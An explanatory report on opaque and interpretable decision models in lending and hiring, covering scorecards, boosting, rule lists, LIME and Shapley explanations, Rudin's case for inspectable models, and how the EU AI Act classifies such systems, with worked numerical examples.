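# Black-Box and Glass-Box Decision Systems in Credit and Hiring, and What Transparency Can Disclose

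## What makes a decision system opaque or inspectable

In lending and hiring, a decision system is a procedure that turns recorded facts about a person into a score, a ranking or a verdict. The simplest kind is the scorecard, which adds a fixed number of points for each fact and compares the total with a pass mark. It is called a glass box because anyone with the points table can repeat the calculation. The other extreme, called a black box, is a model that a computer has fitted to thousands of past cases, with so many interacting parts that its own builders cannot follow one decision from start to finish.

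People disagree about how lenders and employers should answer for the decisions of such systems. One camp would allow only models that people can read. Another accepts complex models as long as a second procedure explains their outputs afterwards. A third cares less about how a model works internally than about testing its effects on large numbers of people.

### Two refusals

A woman asks her bank for a loan to repair her roof. A credit agency has computed a score from her income and payment history, and the bank compares the score with a cut-off and refuses the loan. A man applies for a job as a warehouse planner. The employer's software compares his CV with the job description and with records of earlier hires, labels him a "low fit" and ranks him 140th of 200 applicants, but the recruiter reads only the top five applications. Both cases are invented but follow worked examples in the European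 Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

What could the bank and the employer, the *deployers* of these systems, tell them? There are five different things to disclose.

| What the deployer discloses | The loan | The job |
|---|---|---|
| The use of a system | A computed score played a part in the refusal | Software ranked the CVs before a recruiter saw any |
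| The data | The income and payment records behind the score | The facts the software extracted from the CV |
| The model | The formula and the cut-off | The rule that turns a CV into a fit score |
| The reasons for one decision | "Two missed payments in two years" | "No experience with stock-planning software" |
| The results across many people | Refusal rates for different groups | The shares of women and men who reach the shortlist |

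A deployer can disclose any one of these and withhold the rest. If the man learns that software ranked him, he still doesn't know why he came 140th. If the formula is simple enough, the woman could use it and her data to work out the reasons for her result, but not how the bank treats other people, since that depends on who applies. Statistics on refusals would not show that her file included somebody else's debt.

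People easily confuse the reasons for one decision with the fairness of a system's results overall. In 2019 a woman complained that Apple's credit card business had turned down her request for more credit while offering her husband twenty times her limit. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, company representatives reportedly told her that they did not know why but swore they were not discriminating: "It's just the algorithm." They could not give reasons for the one decision, yet they vouched for the results across all customers, which staff handling a complaint were hardly placed to know. New York's financial regulator later investigated and found no unlawful discrimination, so the assurance may well have been right, but it did not explain why her request was turned down.

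### Black boxes and glass boxes

The term "black box" came to the theory of machines from electrical engineering. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on the general study of control and communication, describes an engineer faced with a sealed box with terminals. He can apply any voltage to the input and watch the output, and must deduce from this what he can about the contents. Ashby mentions a case in which someone had to decide, without opening a defective secret bomb-sight, whether to send it for repair or scrap it.

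Two of Ashby's conclusions about black boxes apply to lending. An outsider can learn about the box only from the record of its inputs and outputs. This record does not determine how the box works inside, because indefinitely many different circuits can produce the same behaviour. A tester who sends a bank thousands of made-up applications can therefore find out which ones it refuses, but can't tell from the refusals alone how the bank decides, because two banks that refuse exactly the same people may use different calculations.

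The legal scholar Frank Pasquale gave the phrase "black box" its political sense. *The Black Box Society* (2015) plays on the phrase's second meaning, an aircraft's recorder, because companies record people ever more closely while people cannot see what companies do with the record. Pasquale writes that a bad credit score may cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, yet the borrower will never understand exactly how the agency calculated it. An analytics firm may also score a worker as "unreliable" and never tell her. Ashby's box is sealed as a condition of the problem, but in Pasquale's account companies have reasons to keep the box sealed. He uses "opacity" to mean incomprehensibility that somebody could remedy.

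"Glass box" has a narrower and more technical history. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) described a free Microsoft software package and used "glassbox" for models built to be intelligible, such as linear models and lists of if-then rules. It used "blackbox" for techniques that explain a system already in use, however opaque it is. In this usage, "glassbox" describes a model's form, regardless of who may look at it.

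In this report, a black box is a decision system whose route from input to output people cannot follow, because it is too complex, because its owner keeps it secret, or both. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the same two grounds and argues that high-stakes decisions should not use black boxes. A glass box is a decision system whose whole calculation a competent person can read and check. Some systems fall between the two. Rudin describes a range with fully transparent models at one end and lightly constrained models further along, such as those whose score may never fall when a certain input rises.

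### From a readable sum to an unreadable one

Logistic regression is a standard method in credit scoring and sits near the transparent end. It estimates the chance of an event, here that a borrower defaults, from a weighted sum of facts. Suppose a bank's computer has found these weights in past loans:

s = −3 + 0.8 × (missed payments in two years) + 2 × (share of card limit in use)

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns the sum s into a probability between 0 and 1. The woman with the leaking roof has missed two payments and uses half her card limit, so s is −3 + 1.6 + 1, or −0.4, and her estimated chance of default is 40%. If the bank lends only when the estimate is below 25%, it refuses her. With one missed payment instead of two, s would be −1.2 and the estimate 23%, so she would get the loan. Anyone who has the formula can check this and see that the bank's model ignores her age and address.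 If the bank rescales the weights and rounds them to whole points, it has a scorecard.

Gradient boosting starts with one guess for everybody, such as the average default rate. It then grows a small decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the errors in that guess. It adds a fraction of the tree's answer to the score and grows the next tree on the errors that remain, repeating this for several hundred rounds. A model with 500 trees, each six questions deep, has up to 64 end points per tree, or 32,000 in all, each holding a number. An applicant's score is the starting guess plus 500 of those numbers, one from each tree. A person could print out every number and redo the addition, but could not give a single figure for how much a missed payment changes the score, because the effect depends on the answers to other questions on the same branch, across many trees.

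The same method can produce opaque or inspectable models, depending on how it is constrained. *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (2023) includes gradient-boosted trees among its interpretable models, provided that each tree is only one or two questions deep. If every tree uses a single fact, all the trees about missed payments can be combined into one curve that a reader can look at. The "explainable boosting machine" of Nori and colleagues, in Microsoft's package, is based on a similar idea. It applies boosting to one fact at a time, in rotation, and produces a lookup table for each fact and a few more for pairs of facts. A person's score is the sum of one number from each table. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) therefore classifies this method as "glass-box", along with ordinary regression, decision trees,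 and a hybrid that feeds the findings of shallow trees into a logistic regression.

A logistic regression on 400 inputs has the same form as the three-term sum above, but few people could understand it. Rudin cites an estimate from psychology that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. This is one reason she treats the number of terms as a useful measure of interpretability for this kind of data. She also doubts that a single definition of interpretability could work for every field.

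People usually compare such models by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a random bad case as riskier than a random good one. For example, suppose a model gave risks of 60% and 30% to two borrowers who defaulted, and 40%, 20% and 10% to three who repaid. There are six ways to pair a defaulter with a repayer, and the model ranked the defaulter as riskier in all but one, the pair with a defaulter at 30% and a repayer at 40%. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

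On a data set about adults' incomes, Nori and colleagues report an AUC of 0.907 for logistic regression and 0.928 for their boosting machine, which means the boosting machine correctly ranked about two more of every hundred pairs of a higher and a lower earner. They ran every method on its default settings, so the figures do not show how well either could perform with tuning. AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that doubled everyone's estimated risk would keep its AUC but reject far more people at the same cut-off.

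### Secrecy, skill and complexity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity, any of which could keep a loan applicant from understanding why a bank refused her. A company or state may deliberately keep a system secret. The person examining the system may lack the technical skill to understand it. The scale and workings of machine learning can also make a system hard to understand, even for experts.

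A decision system can be opaque because it is secret, because the reader lacks the training to understand it, or because the model is too complex, and each problem calls for a different remedy. If a bank keeps a ten-line scorecard secret, the scorecard is a black box to the applicant even though the bank's analysts can read it easily, and publishing it would solve the problem. Publishing a logistic regression would help her less if she doesn't know what an exponent is, but a debt adviser could work through it with her. Publishing a large neural network, a model made of many layers of weighted sums, wouldn't help anyone much, because even the people who trained it couldn't tell from the weights why she was refused. The remedies for that kind of opacity are to build a simpler model, to approximate the complex one in simpler terms, or to test what it does without looking inside.

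The remedies do not substitute for one another. A law that requires disclosure addresses only secrecy, and it may even make matters worse. Pasquale observes that financiers have responded to transparency rules by making transactions more complicated, so that complexity hid what secrecy had hidden before. He thinks regulators should limit added complexity that brings no substantial gain in efficiency. His example comes from finance and does not show that lenders choose complex scoring models for the same reason. They may want better predictions. But a regulator cannot tell which motive a lender has just from seeing that its model is hard to follow.

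### Who is asking

Opacity also depends on who wants to understand the system and for what purpose. A credit applicant or job candidate mostly wants to know why the decision was made, whether the facts behind it were right, and whether anything could change the outcome. A few accurate sentences may help her more than access to the complete model.

As deployers, lenders need to know when a score is unreliable, and employers need to know what raises a candidate's ranking. They may lack this information because the system often comes from an outside vendor, which may not disclose the model. In one of the European Commission's examples, a credit agency runs the scoring system and gives only the scores to whoever decides on the loan. The bank employee who refuses the loan may then know little more than the applicant about how the score was produced.

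Regulators look for patterns, so they need results across many people and sometimes the model as well, which they can inspect in confidence without making it public. A court usually has one dispute to decide, and may need the data and calculation behind a single decision, along with an expert to interpret them. A disclosure that satisfies one audience can be useless to another. The woman with the roof would learn nothing from 32,000 numbers, and "two missed payments" would not help a regulator who suspects that a bank treats women worse than men.

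### Why EU law calls both uses high-risk

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies both invented cases as "high-risk". Annex III of the Act, which lists particular uses of AI in eight sensitive areas, includes recruitment and the credit scoring of individuals.

The EU's AI Act generally classes AI systems used in recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk. For recruitment, the European Commission explains that hiring is the main way into the labour market, so a decision at this stage can shape a person's career and livelihood, and that employers hold far more power and information than candidates. For credit, lawmakers explain in Recital 58 of the Act that a score determines a person's access to money and to services such as housing, electricity and telecommunications, and that scoring may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination, for example by ethnic origin or gender.

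The European Commission reads the EU AI Act as classifying a system by the purpose its provider intends, not by how opaque it is. A readable credit model can therefore be high-risk, while an opaque model that only detects forged identity papers is not. Human review doesn't change the category. A recruiter who reads the top five CVs can overrule the software, but its ranking still influences whom she considers, which is enough to make the system high-risk. The Act exempts narrow or preparatory tasks, such as converting file formats, but never systems that profile people.

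The same draft excludes from the category a system that a lender uses solely for holiday loans, because such loans are not an essential service. It also excludes a system that only sets prices, even if that system uses a credit score. The Act itself covers only software that meets its definition of an AI system. Such software must infer from its inputs how to produce its outputs, and the European Commission notes that some automated decision software does not. A points table that a credit officer wrote by hand might therefore fall outside the Act altogether, however much it affects the applicant. These readings come from a draft, and even the final guidelines will not bind the EU's Court of Justice.

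The AI Act allows high-risk systems but gives their providers and deployers extra duties, which are due to apply from December 2027. One of these duties, under Article 86, is to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to any affected person who asks.

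## The case for using only inspectable models

Article 86 requires a deployer to explain a decision, but lets it use a model nobody can read and work out the explanation afterwards. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people who make high-stakes decisions should not have that freedom. She made this argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019.

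### Why explanations of black boxes go wrong

She first criticizes post hoc explanations, which a second procedure produces after the model has run. This procedure is usually a simpler model that approximates the first. If the approximation matched the original for every possible applicant, by the same calculation, the lender could replace the original with it, so the system would have been inspectable all along. If the lender still needs the original, the two must differ somewhere, and the explanation is false for the applicants on whom they differ. An approximation that matches the model's output 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and a refused applicant can't tell whether it is wrong about hers.

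A model that imitates every output of another model may still misdescribe how the original calculates them. One example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US judges and parole boards use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, with race among the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation that relies on race can reproduce the scores of a model that uses only age and criminal record. She prefers to call such imitations "summaries of predictions".

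This argument works better against an imitation of the whole model than against a statement about one decision. A bank can rerun its black box with the applicant's debt reduced by $1,000 and truthfully report that the applicant would then have got the loan. Rudin objects that such statements are not enough. The reported change may not be the easiest one for the applicant to make, and the statement doesn't help anyone combine the score with facts from outside the data. COMPAS, for instance, ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but she suspects that many don't know it is missing.

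### Errors that nobody can trace

Rudin's second argument is about scoring mistakes, which a parole board can't notice if it sees only the final number. According to *Opening the Black Box*, a Duke University interview with her, Glenn Rodriguez was a model prisoner in upstate New York when the parole board turned him down. In her lecture slides, Rudin blames a miscalculated COMPAS score. People enter the score's more than 130 inputs by hand. If they mistype 1% of entries, she calculates, more than half of all surveys will contain an error. If errors are independent, the figure is about 73% (1 − 0.99^130), compared with 5% for a score with five inputs.

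Rodriguez's case is better evidence against secrecy and long questionnaires than against complexity. Rudin herself says the documentation suggests that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. Publishing the formula would not have been enough for Rodriguez, who also needed to see the data entered about him. Duke Today's *Opening the Lid on Criminal Sentencing Software* (2017) mentions that a model built on one state's data may work badly in another, an error that no prisoner could find in his own file.

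She sees a commercial reason why such scores persist. The company that sells the score earns money from each prediction, while the prisoner suffers the consequences of a wrong one. Competitors can easily copy a short formula, so a vendor that wants to protect its product has a reason to make the model complicated.

### The rule she proposes

She proposes a legal rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box where an inspectable model performs equally well. Companies that make black boxes would have to make sure no such model exists. She thinks the rule could exclude commercial scores for predicting re-arrest and "possibly credit scoring models". She also offers a weaker version, under which an organisation that introduces a black box must report how accurate the inspectable alternatives are. This would at least force it to try some. She concedes that if lawmakers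 applied the strict rule too broadly, it might keep companies out of fields where machine learning could do good.

The strict rule allows a black box when it predicts better than any inspectable model. Rudin expects this to be rare for tables of meaningful facts, since data that permit many equally good models probably permit an inspectable one. But someone would have to decide how much better the black box must be. Otherwise, a lender could claim an exemption because its black box correctly ranks one more pair of borrowers in a thousand.

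In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) has since restricted the claim to "noisy" problems, in which the same facts can lead to different outcomes. Lending is noisy because one of two borrowers with identical files may lose her job. Recognising a chair in a photograph is not, and she accepts that enormous neural networks perform better there. She calls a model "simple" if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. This includes models with curves, and she considers purely linear models too simple for many purposes. The risk of re-arrest, for example, falls with age and then levels off, which a single weight for age cannot express.

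### How a scorecard works

The scorecard is the traditional inspectable model in lending, and *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) still starts from one because regulators can audit it fact by fact. To build it, an analyst cuts each fact into bins, such as card balances below 30% of the limit, from 30% to 80%, and above 80%. Missing values usually get a bin of their own, according to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026). The analyst then gives each bin a "weight of evidence", which compares its share of the good borrowers with its share of the bad ones:

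WoE = ln [ (good borrowers in bin / all good borrowers) ÷ (bad borrowers in bin / all bad borrowers) ]

Suppose 9,000 past borrowers repaid and 1,000 defaulted. The bin above 80% contains 900 of those who repaid (10%) and 300 of those who defaulted (30%), so its weight is ln(0.10 / 0.30), or −1.10. If the lowest bin contains 60% of those who repaid and 30% of those who defaulted, its weight is ln(0.60 / 0.30), or +0.69. A weight of zero means average risk (*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, 2025).

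Simply adding up these weights would count the same trouble twice, because people with high balances also tend to miss payments. Logistic regression corrects for this by giving each fact a multiplier fitted to past loans. The analyst then converts the result into points. The scorecard in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) assigns 500 points to odds of 50 good borrowers to one bad, and each additional 20 points doubles the odds.

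Analysts usually check the bins by hand. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) calls this very time-consuming but useful for spotting implausible patterns and unrepresentative samples. Binning loses little information, but the method misses interactions between variables. A customer of twenty years loses as many points for a high balance as a new customer does, unless the analyst adds a line for that combination.

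In an invented scorecard, everyone starts at 600 points. The lender subtracts 60 points for card balances above 80% of the limit, subtracts 40 for a missed payment in the past year, and adds 30 for a credit history over five years. The pass mark is 560. A man with high balances, a missed payment and a short history scores 600 − 60 − 40, or 500, and the lender refuses him.

| What changes | New score | Result |
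|---|---|---|
| He pays down his cards | 560 | Pass |
| The missed payment drops out | 540 | Refusal |
| His history passes five years | 530 | Refusal |
| The missed payment drops out and his history passes five years | 570 | Pass |

The applicant can also use this scorecard to measure the effect of an error. If the missed payment was somebody else's, the error took 40 points off his score, but the lender would have refused him even without it. Rodriguez could not calculate the effect of an error on his COMPAS score.

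The three facts can combine in eight ways, and checking all eight shows that the card is equivalent to two rules, either of which is enough for a refusal: high balances with a missed payment, or high balances with a short history. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) explains that the most common models in financial risk scoring, which add up stepped curves, can be converted into sets of such rules.

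They use this to argue that a lender may keep an inspectable model secret as long as it gives true reasons. It could tell the man that it refused him for "balances above 80% and a missed payment". That is one of the model's rules, and it reveals little to a competitor trying to copy the model. This new position is a concession to business, because in 2019 Rudin had counted any proprietary formula as a black box.

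The concession could mislead the man, who might reasonably conclude that he only has to wait for the missed payment to drop out. This would take him to 540, because he also meets the second rule. Zhong and colleagues would have the lender add that there may be other reasons. The man would then know that his information was incomplete, but not what was missing.

### Sparse rule lists

A computer can also search for rules directly. Rudin shows a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS produced to predict arrest within two years. The list predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, these three rules did about as well as COMPAS, which has 130 inputs.

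CORELS looks for the list that makes this sum as small as possible:

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The analyst chooses λ, the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must remove at least one error per hundred cases to be worth including. Older methods add conditions one by one without reconsidering earlier choices, and may end up with 200 where five would do. CORELS mathematically eliminates large groups of lists, so it can find the best one without trying them all. On the Florida data, the search took less than a minute. A related program, RiskSLIM, searches in a similar way for the best whole-number points for a scorecard, because rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression tends to make it less accurate.

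Anyone who reads the Florida list can see that its first rule uses sex. Lenders usually may not use race or gender in a scorecard, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), and either would be hard to hide in a list of three rules.

### Learned curves and small trees

The explainable boosting machine replaces the analyst's bins with curves that a computer learns. Nori and colleagues give it a formula that, for loans, amounts to this:

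log-odds of default = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a starting value, f₁ is the curve for the first fact, such as card use, and f₁₂ is a table for a pair of facts, such as card use and length of history. The log-odds is the sum s from the logistic regression in the first section, so the same formula turns it into a probability.

All the curves start flat, and boosting then adjusts them in small steps, one fact at a time. Because each step is small, the order of the facts hardly matters. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) reports that training can take up to ten thousand rounds. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, report that the software trains several such models on different samples of the data and averages their curves, which makes the result more stable.

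In their experiment with data on adults' incomes, sex was the fourth most influential input. They then retuned the model with a penalty for predicting high incomes at different rates for men and women, and sex fell to tenth place while the AUC stayed at 0.928. An analyst can read these rankings directly from the model's curves. But a smaller role for sex doesn't prove that women and men now get similar predictions, because other inputs may carry the same information.

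Penalised logistic tree regression stays closer to what banks already do. Dumitrescu, Hué and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for credit scoring*, designed it to give logistic regression some of the power of tree-based methods. It first grows small decision trees to find useful dividing lines. A tree with one split might produce the yes-or-no fact "card use above 80%", and a tree with two splits might produce "card use below 80% and history over five years". The second is an interaction that an analyst building a scorecard would otherwise have to think of.

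The second step puts all these facts and the original ones into a logistic regression. Twenty original facts make 190 pairs, so the regression penalizes large weights, and a suitable penalty makes most weights zero. The remaining facts form something like a long scorecard.

### Can people read them?

A model can have a readable form and still confuse its readers. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, tested 36 AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JP Morgan. They showed participants the weights of logistic models with only two inputs and asked how much the output would change if one input changed. The most common answer was "don't know", and few answers were right. The participants did not know what kind of model it was, which made the task harder than it would be for a bank's own analyst.

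The difficulty is that a weight has no fixed effect on a probability. In one of the researchers' examples, a weight of 1.61 multiplies the odds by five, which raises one person's risk from 10% to 36% and another's from 25% to 62.5%. When the researchers replaced the S-shaped formula with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1, the success rate rose by 23 to 50 percentage points. But the straight line turns every risk below 7% into zero. On data from the online lender Lending Club, it turned about 80% of some models' predictions into 0 or 1. A lender that needs to distinguish a 2% risk from a 6% one could not use it. Scorecards avoid the original difficulty by stating the pass mark in points, so the applicant only has to add.

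Curves are harder to read than points. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) reported a user study in which the number of kinks in a curve explained 86.4% of the variation in how demanding people found it. An explainable boosting machine with forty jagged curves is therefore too hard to read to be a glass box, even though it is called one. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) likewise calls models of this type highly interpretable only when their curves are few and smooth.

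Defenders answer that lenders can use fewer facts. Schwartz and colleagues trained a black box on all the facts in the Lending Club data, ranked the facts by their influence, and built inspectable models from the top ten. They dropped 88.5% of the inputs and report performance comparable to the black box. Rudin does not object to using black boxes for this kind of exploration. Lenders may also have a choice of curves, since *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that models with similar accuracy can look quite different. These are good answers, but they mean a regulator would have to limit a model's size as well as its type.

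### When facts overlap

Suppose a lender gets each applicant's credit card balance from two agencies, A and B. Its scorecard could subtract 60 points for a high balance at A and ignore B, subtract 30 for each, or subtract 100 for A and add 40 for B. As long as the agencies report the same balance, all three scorecards give every applicant the same score, but the third makes a high balance at B look like a good thing.

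Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, generated data in which one input could largely stand in for another, and fitted one additive model with each. The average error hardly changed, from 0.528 to 0.539, but a reader looking at each model's curves would have named a different input as important. They urge restraint in calling such models interpretable. Shree Charran R (2023), in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*, warns that explainable boosting machines can show spurious interactions when inputs are redundant.

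Rudin regards this instability as an advantage. If several versions predict equally well, an expert can choose the one that makes the most sense without losing accuracy. She also says the weights don't have to represent causes. Past crimes help predict future ones without causing them, and a model that uses past crimes can still be interpretable.

This defends the model as a prediction tool, but the choice of scorecard can still matter to an applicant. If agency B wrongly reports a high balance and agency A does not, he loses nothing on the first scorecard, loses 30 points on the second, and gains 40 on the third. The lender can tell him exactly how it used his data on any of the three, but it may have no good reason for having chosen that scorecard.

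### Opaque inputs and wrong targets

Suppose the lender replaces the line about card balances with "subtract 60 for a fraud score above 70", and buys the fraud score from a vendor that keeps its method secret. The applicant can still add up the points but does not know why he lost those 60. To be consistent, a defender of inspectable models would have to require that every input be inspectable too, and a lender cannot meet that requirement without the vendor's help.

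In hiring the problem is harder to avoid, because much of the information is in free text. Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate language processing, so a black box may have to extract information from the CV before a scorecard can add up the points. The best defence is to use only inputs that the candidate can check. He can tell whether "no experience with stock planning" is true, however the software extracted it, but he can't check a "communication score" of 62.

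A readable model may also predict the wrong thing. COMPAS predicts arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. If an employer fits a scorecard to its past hiring decisions, it will predict which candidates recruiters liked, which may have little to do with who did the job well. A candidate could check every line of the points table without discovering this, because the table doesn't show which outcome the points predict.

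Rudin replies that people find such faults more easily in a model they can read. When she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, the power company's engineers could follow her logistic regressions, and she says their comments helped her team correct the data. She also cites a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of machine. Rudin writes that somebody would have noticed this with an interpretable model "or even an explainable model". So she accepts that an imperfect explanation of a black box can be good enough for finding faults, though she considers it too unreliable to justify a decision about a person.

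## The case for complex models with explanations added

Many people who build complex models think Rudin is too strict, and would let a lender justify a refusal with an explanation produced afterwards. They argue first that a weaker model misjudges more people. Suppose a bank can make 1,000 loans, and switching from a scorecard to a complex model would replace 20 borrowers who would default with 20 who would repay. The bank loses less money, 20 people get loans they would have been denied, and 20 others avoid debts they could not have repaid. Similarly, an employer whose software predicts job performance better than a points table would hire some good workers the table would have missed.

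According to *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, banks that keep to simple models lose predictive power, which leads to higher reserves or more defaults. Schwartz and colleagues cite estimates that machine learning could cut banks' regulatory capital requirements by 12.4% to 17%. These benefits depend on the complex model predicting better, which a lender has to establish on its own data.

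### What the applicant and the regulator need

The argument also depends on affected people losing little when they cannot read the model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list three things people may want from an explanation: to understand why the decision was made, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a better one. They argue that none of these requires explaining the model's internal logic. For example, a man who earns £30,000 and learns that he would have got the loan if he earned £45,000 has information he can check and perhaps act on.

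*Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) extends the argument to regulators who can understand only simple descriptions of a lender's model. Such a regulator could ban every model too complex to describe completely, or it could allow complex models but check a simple summary of each, such as a linear regression showing how the scores depend on a few key facts. The ban is better only if the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe simply than the difference between what the lender and the regulator want. Otherwise, the regulator does better to allow complex models and focus its checks on the points where the two disagree. In tests on credit data, complex models regulated with such checks fitted better than simple ones and could reduce disparities between groups. Regulating this way requires the regulator to know where it and the lender disagree.

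### Probing the model around one applicant

One of the best-known explanation methods is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model, using only inputs and outputs. To explain the low fit score of the man who applied to be a warehouse planner, an analyst would:

1. make several thousand copies of his CV, each with some words deleted at random;
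2. run the hiring software on every copy and record the score;
3. give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more words are missing;
4. choose a few words and fit a simple sum of points for them to the scores, so that errors on the most heavily weighted copies count most.

The result is a short list of words, each with points for or against the applicant. The list applies only to CVs similar to his, and a simple sum may fit the model badly even for those if the model is very irregular. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies of the CV and reporting it with the explanation.

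"Why Should I Trust You?" applies LIME to a program that classified online posts as Christian or atheist with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheist group. Nobody could have detected the reliance on irrelevant words from the accuracy figure alone. An employer could use LIME to find a similar fault in its CV software, but Rudin already accepts this use of explanations.

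Justifying a decision is harder because the numbers themselves matter. The scorecard from the last section starts at 600, subtracts 60 for high card balances and 40 for a missed payment, adds 30 for a credit history over five years, and has a pass mark of 560. Suppose the lender adds an interaction that subtracts another 30 points when high balances and a missed payment occur together. A real black box may have thousands of interactions, but one is enough to create the difficulty. The man with high balances, a missed payment and a short history now scores 470.

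With three facts there are only eight possible applicants, so an analyst can run LIME on all of them. If a copy of the man's file loses half its weight with each change, the best-fitting sum gives −80 points for his balances, −60 for the missed payment and −30 for the short history. His score comes out at 473 instead of 470, because no simple sum can reproduce the interaction exactly. If each change cuts the weight to a tenth, the figure for his balances becomes −87. The analyst has to choose how fast the weight falls, and the man's explanation depends on that choice. Wachter and colleagues object that local approximations of this kind can give widely different estimates of a fact's importance, even for a model with a single input.

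### Dividing the gap between two applicants

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used the Shapley value to make the points add up to the score exactly. This formula from game theory divides a joint gain among the players who produced it. Here the players are the facts about the applicant, and the formula divides the gap between his score and a reference score. If the reference is an applicant with low balances, no missed payment and a long history, who scores 630, the gap is 470 − 630, or −160.

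To divide the 160-point difference, an analyst starts with the reference applicant and changes one fact at a time until the file matches the man's, noting the change in score at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order. Changing the balances lowers the score by 60 points if it happens before the missed payment is changed, and by 90 if it happens after, because it then also triggers the interaction. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. Three facts have six orders, and the balances come before the missed payment in three of them, so their average effect is a drop of (3 × 60 + 3 × 90) / 6, or 75 points. By the same reasoning, the missed payment lowers the score by 40 or 70 points, 55 on average, and the short history always lowers it by 30. The three shares, −75, −55 and −30, add up to −160.

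The general formula for the share of fact i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of facts, S is any set of facts that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of facts in S. The sum runs over all such sets. v(S) is the score of an imaginary person who has the applicant's values for the facts in S and the reference values for the rest. The second bracket is therefore the effect of changing fact i once the facts in S have changed. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i.

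Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way to divide the score that meets three conditions: the shares add up exactly, an absent fact gets nothing, and a fact's share does not fall if the model changes so that the fact counts for at least as much as before, whatever the other facts are. They also find weights for the altered copies that make LIME's fitting procedure produce Shapley values. Unlike the halving weights above, these weights force the fitted sum to match the model exactly at both the applicant and the reference.

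The proof does not specify the reference. In Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, the reference is the model's average prediction, and the analyst fills in missing facts with values typical of other people. A common shortcut treats the facts as independent of each other, which can produce unrealistic combinations, such as a balance ten times the card limit. The exact calculation needs eight runs of the model for three facts and about a million for twenty, so analysts usually rely on approximations or on faster methods for decision trees.

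Lundberg and Lee agree with Rudin that the best explanation of a simple model, such as a scorecard, is the model itself. They disagree with her only about models too complex to serve as their own explanation.

### A share is not an effect

The man now knows that his balances account for 75 of the 160 points. He might add 75 to 470, get 545, and wrongly conclude that paying down his cards would not be enough to pass.

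| Fact | Shapley share | Gain from curing it alone | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High balances | −75 | +90 | 560 | Pass |
| Missed payment | −55 | +70 | 540 | Refusal |
| Short history | −30 | +30 | 500 | Refusal |

The 30-point interaction disappears if either of its two causes does, so fixing the balances recovers all of it. The Shapley calculation gives each cause half of it, because both contributed and the shares have to add up to 160. The gains in the table add up to 190, because the first two both include the interaction. Both columns are correct. The shares describe how the model arrived at the difference between him and one other applicant, which may interest a bank's risk department, but he needs the gains if he wants to know what would get him the loan.

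The two columns in this example at least rank the facts in the same order. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which the rankings differ. A short history and heavy card use together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 each to the short history and the card use, so a letter limited to two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting the card use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed facts. If the lender had recorded the card use wrongly, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

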